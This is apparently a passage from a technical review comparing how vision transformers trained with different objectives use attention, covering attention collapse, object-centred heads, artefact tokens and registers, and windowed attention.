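*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) removed this problem for two of the families. It compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, which reconstructs masked patches, using ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet for both.

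In the later layers of MoCo v3, almost every patch attends to the same places, usually the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues call this attention collapse and measure it with normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

$I(q,k)$ measures how much knowing the attending patch $q$ reveals about the attended patch $k$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two patches each split their attention evenly between the two, the NMI is 0, because the attending patch makes no difference to which patch is attended. If each gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the other, the NMI is 0.53. The later layers of MoCo v3 have much lower NMI than those of SimMIM.

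A collapsed head adds nearly the same vector to every patch token of an image. This vector differs between images, so the head can still carry information about the image as a whole. Park and colleagues found that MoCo's attention layers move the tokens of different images apart without spreading out the tokens within an image, while SimMIM's layers mostly do the reverse. This fits the finding that view-matching models do better with a linear classifier on frozen features, while masked-reconstruction models do better at object detection, which requires telling locations apart.

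On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than either SimMIM or a supervised model. Fine-grained noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's, which suggests that SimMIM relies more on texture. The later layers mattered most in MoCo v3 and the early layers in SimMIM. Park and colleagues suspect that SimMIM's last few layers act as a decoder, which turns the representation back into image content. That would also affect comparisons between masked models, because BEiT's decoder is part of the vision transformer, while MAE's is separate and discarded after training.

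Later theoretical work supports the main contrast. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) shows that, under a simplified model of the data, masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

Newer models fit less neatly into the two families. Park and colleagues found that training on the sum of the two losses beat training on either one alone, and DINOv2's loss also combines view matching with a term for masked patches. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) found that most last-layer heads in a DINOv2 model still concentrate on the centre of the image when averaged over images. Within a single image, however, the heads pick out different content, so similar average maps don't rule out different roles.

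### Object-centred heads in DINO and masked autoencoders

Attention maps usually show where the class token looks. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that this mixes information about objects with information about the whole scene, so they compare patches with one another instead. For each head, they scale the patches' query vectors to length 1, take the dot product of every pair, and apply softmax to each row. They do the same for keys and values, and average the three tables:

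$$A_r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{r}\,\tilde{r}^{\top}}{\tau}\right) \text{ for } r \in \{q, k, v\}, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(A_q + A_k + A_v)$$

This compares queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values, whereas attention compares queries with keys. Patches of the same object should have similar vectors, so the object should stand out as a block of high similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is 60, which makes the softmax weights nearly equal. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 become weights of 0.503 and 0.497. The result is therefore close to a plain average of the three sets of cosines.

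The heads are then selected without labels:

1. For one image, flatten each head's table $A$ into a long vector.
2. Sort the heads from all layers into five groups with similar vectors, using the k-means algorithm.
3. Call the group with the most final-layer heads object-centred, because earlier work had found object information to be strongest there.
4. Repeat for 4,000 photographs and count how often each head falls into the object-centred group.

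In a base-sized DINOv3 model, four of the 12 final-layer heads seldom belonged to the group, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 often did (layers are numbered from 0 to 11). In a large DINO model with 24 layers, the 16 strongly active heads were all in the last three layers, with ten in the last, five in the second-to-last and one in the third-to-last. This contrasts with Rawlekar and colleagues' description of object information as distributed across the network.

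To check that the selected heads locate objects, they used the heads in TokenCut, a method that divides an image's patches into foreground and background. They counted a success when the resulting box overlapped a real object's box by more than half. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of labelled photographs, the original method with DINOv3 succeeded on 26.0% of images. Selected heads from the final layer raised this to 27.5%, and selected heads from all layers raised it to 30.8%. The comparison has no control with random heads from the same layers, so some of the second gain might come simply from using more layers.

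A masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet showed a similar spread over layers, and some of its final-layer heads also fell outside the object-centred group. Its maps were noisier than DINO's, with blurred object boundaries and more background. This comparison is a judgement from example images, because the object-finding test covered only DINOv2 and DINOv3.

The selection rule also suits DINO better than it suits a masked autoencoder. With 12 final-layer heads and five groups, one group must contain at least three of those heads, so the method always returns an "object-centred" group, even if no head responds to objects. The final layers of reconstruction models mix short- and long-range heads, so the group with the most final-layer heads may have a different role in those models. Choosing the group by its overlap with outlined objects would make the comparison fairer.

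### Artefact tokens and registers

The scattered spots in supervised models and CLIP are probably artefact tokens, which have unusually long vectors and attract a large share of attention even though their patches show nothing of special interest. Nozawa and colleagues follow work by Darcet and colleagues, who removed the artefacts by giving the model registers. A register is an extra learned token that belongs to no patch, so it can take up attention without marking a place in the image.

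Artefacts can spoil an attention map. Suppose an object covers 40 of 196 patches and each of them gets 1.5% of the class token's attention. The average patch gets 1/196, or 0.51%, so a mask of the above-average patches outlines the object. If a background patch now gets 70% of the attention and the other patches' shares shrink in proportion, each object patch gets 0.45%. The average is still 0.51%, so the object disappears from the mask. If a register gets the 70% instead, the average over the patches drops to 0.15% and the object stays in the mask.

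Nozawa and colleagues used this type of mask, based on the average attention of the last layer's heads, to compare public models. They found artefacts in DeiT III (a later version of DeiT), CLIP and DINOv2, and clearer maps in DINOv2 with registers. DeiT III learned only from the usual ImageNet, so a larger dataset isn't necessary for artefacts to appear. They also trained DINOv2 models on ImageNet themselves. The table combines both sets of results, with scores for mean intersection over union in percent:

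| Model | Training images | ImageNet outlines | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 38.21 | 37.98 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captioned images | 47.06 | 45.37 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | LVD-142M | 52.35 | 52.75 |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-L/14 | LVD-142M | 53.71 | 55.50 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 51.94 | 49.66 |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 63.67 | 58.10 |

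The other rows make it hard to trust the ranking of training objectives that the first three rows suggest. The two DINOv2 models with registers share a basic training method but were trained on different images and have different patch sizes. They differ by 10 points on the ImageNet outlines, more than CLIP and DINOv2 do. Model size matters too, since a base-sized version of the last model scored 68.32.

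Registers also help some models more than others. On the ImageNet outlines, they add almost 12 points in the models trained on ImageNet but only 1.4 in the public models, where the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.14% to 73.95%.

### Changing the loss and retraining

Comparing already trained models can't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. Nozawa and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they retrained the same architecture on the same images after adding two terms to DINOv2's loss to encourage different heads to focus on different regions.

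For the first term, they choose a random box in the image and find the five last-layer heads, out of 16, that attend to it most. They set the other heads' outputs to zero and train the student's output for the whole image to match the teacher's output for the box alone. The second term does the same for the area outside the box, and the teacher's input is the image with the box hidden.

After retraining, different heads concentrated on different parts of the image, and their average map still covered most of it. On an entropy scale where perfectly even attention scores 1, the average for a single head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, while the entropy of the heads' average map fell only from 0.927 to 0.917. The segmentation score on ImageNet rose from 63.67 to 67.29, but the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 82.6% to 81.8%.

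This shows that the loss can change what heads attend to when the architecture and images stay the same. But unlike labels, captions and ordinary view matching, the added terms select heads by their attention and train them directly, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between, say, DeiT and DINO comes from their objectives.

### Windowed attention

Architecture can also change what heads do. In Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to windows, no single component responded strongly to a feature, but it was unclear whether the windows were responsible. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* by training two 32-layer vision transformers from scratch, each connected to a small language model, on the same set of about 10 million examples. One used full attention in every layer,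 while the other restricted attention to separate windows of 64 patches in 28 of its layers.

For each head, they add up the attention that every patch receives from all the others, and test how well this total separates foreground patches from background patches. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random foreground patch receives more attention than a random background patch. If two foreground patches receive 5 and 3, and two background patches receive 4 and 1, the foreground patch wins three of the four comparisons and the AUROC is 0.75. A head that prefers the background is just as specialised as one that prefers the foreground, so the score is

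$$S_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\; 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

It ranges from 0.5 for no separation to 1. The researchers average it over images, layers and heads. They also tried sliding windows, in which each patch attends to the 64 patches before and after it in a sequence:

| Attention in the 28 layers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.577 |
| Sliding windows, patches ordered by window | 0.588 |
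| Sliding windows, patches ordered row by row | 0.600 |
| Full attention | 0.606 |

The images and training procedure were identical, so restricting attention seems to weaken specialisation, and letting information pass between windows restores much of it. This makes windowed attention a more plausible cause of Swin's weak single components. The effect could be smaller in Swin, though, because it shifts its windows between layers. The experiment used only one random seed, although the full and separate-window models ranked in the same order at every checkpoint.

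He and colleagues also gave each head a sink, which has a similar purpose to a register but is an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention without adding a token. In the models with sliding windows, at least 94% of heads sent more of their background attention than their foreground attention to the sink. With full attention, the sink raised the specialisation score to 0.611 but lowered average performance on 20 image tasks from 40.92 to 39.95, so greater specialisation doesn't guarantee a better model.

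Sixteen public models showed the same split. The 11 with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five with windowed attention scored between 0.584 and 0.586. The windowed group is less varied than it looks, because four of the models share an image encoder design and the fifth has an encoder of the same dimensions.

The public models also allow a rough comparison between objectives. DINOv2 scored 0.626, DINOv3 scored 0.642 and the image-text model SigLIP 2 scored 0.638. In the middle layers, where specialisation was strongest in He and colleagues' own models, DINOv2 scored 0.603, DINOv3 scored 0.627 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.646. The middle-layer gap of 0.043 between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 is nearly as large as the one between full and windowed attention in the matched pair (0.623 against 0.576). The models also differ in data and size, so we can't conclude from these scores that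 captions increase specialisation.

One weakness of the score is that it is calculated separately for each image, so a head that prefers the foreground in one image and the background in another can score as highly as a consistent one. He and colleagues report that heads kept their preference across the images they analysed, but the average score doesn't measure this consistency.

### Sparse dictionaries for several models

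Sparse dictionaries can reveal visual patterns without a list of phrases. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled dictionary atoms by hand and found the shift from colours and lines to objects in CLIP and DINOv2 as well as in the supervised model, with similar proportions of each kind of atom. It trained the dictionaries for all three models on ImageNet images.

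For position, they also used a test that requires no human judgement. It measures how much a patch's location reveals about whether an atom is active there. An atom scores zero if it is active in 10% of patches at every location, and high if it is active throughout the top row and nowhere else. The test can find position-dependent atoms in any model, although CLIP's captions would be a poor source of names for them.

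Models with similar proportions may still have different atoms. Two dictionaries could each consist of 20% colour atoms, with one covering mainly reds and the other mainly blues. Researchers could match atoms by checking whether they are active on the same patches, but even dictionaries trained on the same model differ between runs. An unmatched atom might therefore result from the dictionary's random starting values rather than the model's training objective.

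A single dictionary trained on several models would reduce this problem. Each image would get one set of active atoms, and a separate linear map for each model would reconstruct that model's representation from them. Atoms that help reconstruct every model's representation would be shared, while those that help with only one would be candidates for objective-specific features. The comparison would still need models trained on the same images.

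### Comparison with text projection

Layer ablation and attention maps group the models differently. In the ablation, DINO behaved like DeiT, and CLIP behaved like DINOv2. In the attention maps, the supervised model resembled CLIP, and DINO resembled MoCo v3. These results are compatible because ablation depends on what heads add to the output, while attention maps show where heads get their information. DINO and DeiT could both spread class information over many layers and still attend to different patches.

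The approaches also rank the models differently on segmentation, although both used the same outlined ImageNet images. CLIP scored higher than the DeiT model with both, but DINO came last of the three with text-based heatmaps, while DINOv2 came first with attention maps. DINO and DINOv2 are different models, which may explain some of this difference. Artefact tokens are another plausible cause, because they distort the attention maps of CLIP and DeiT III more than those of DINOv2. For CLIP, the text-based method subtracts the average heatmap over all class names, which removes whatever a token adds equally to every class, so an artefact token that dominates an attention map can largely disappear from the text-based heatmap.

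The two approaches give more similar results on architecture, since single components looked less specialised with windowed attention in both. Both also show that models with different objectives treat backgrounds separately in some way. Text projection found components associated with location in all six models, and foreground and background heads appear in both DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. However, the location components and the background heads may not be the same, because a head that attends to the background could pass on the background's brightness without identifying the place. Scoring every head of one model with both approaches, then removing the heads that rank highly on only one score, would show which score better predicts a loss in recognising places.

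Similar attention maps are also a poor guide to redundancy, because heads that attend to the same object can still add different information about it. The heads in MoCo v3's later layers resemble one another, and Park and colleagues found that making the model deeper mostly added redundant layers. DINO's accuracy falls slowly when its layers are ablated, which fits this finding. But DINOv2's accuracy falls quickly, even though its heads also concentrate on the centre of the image.
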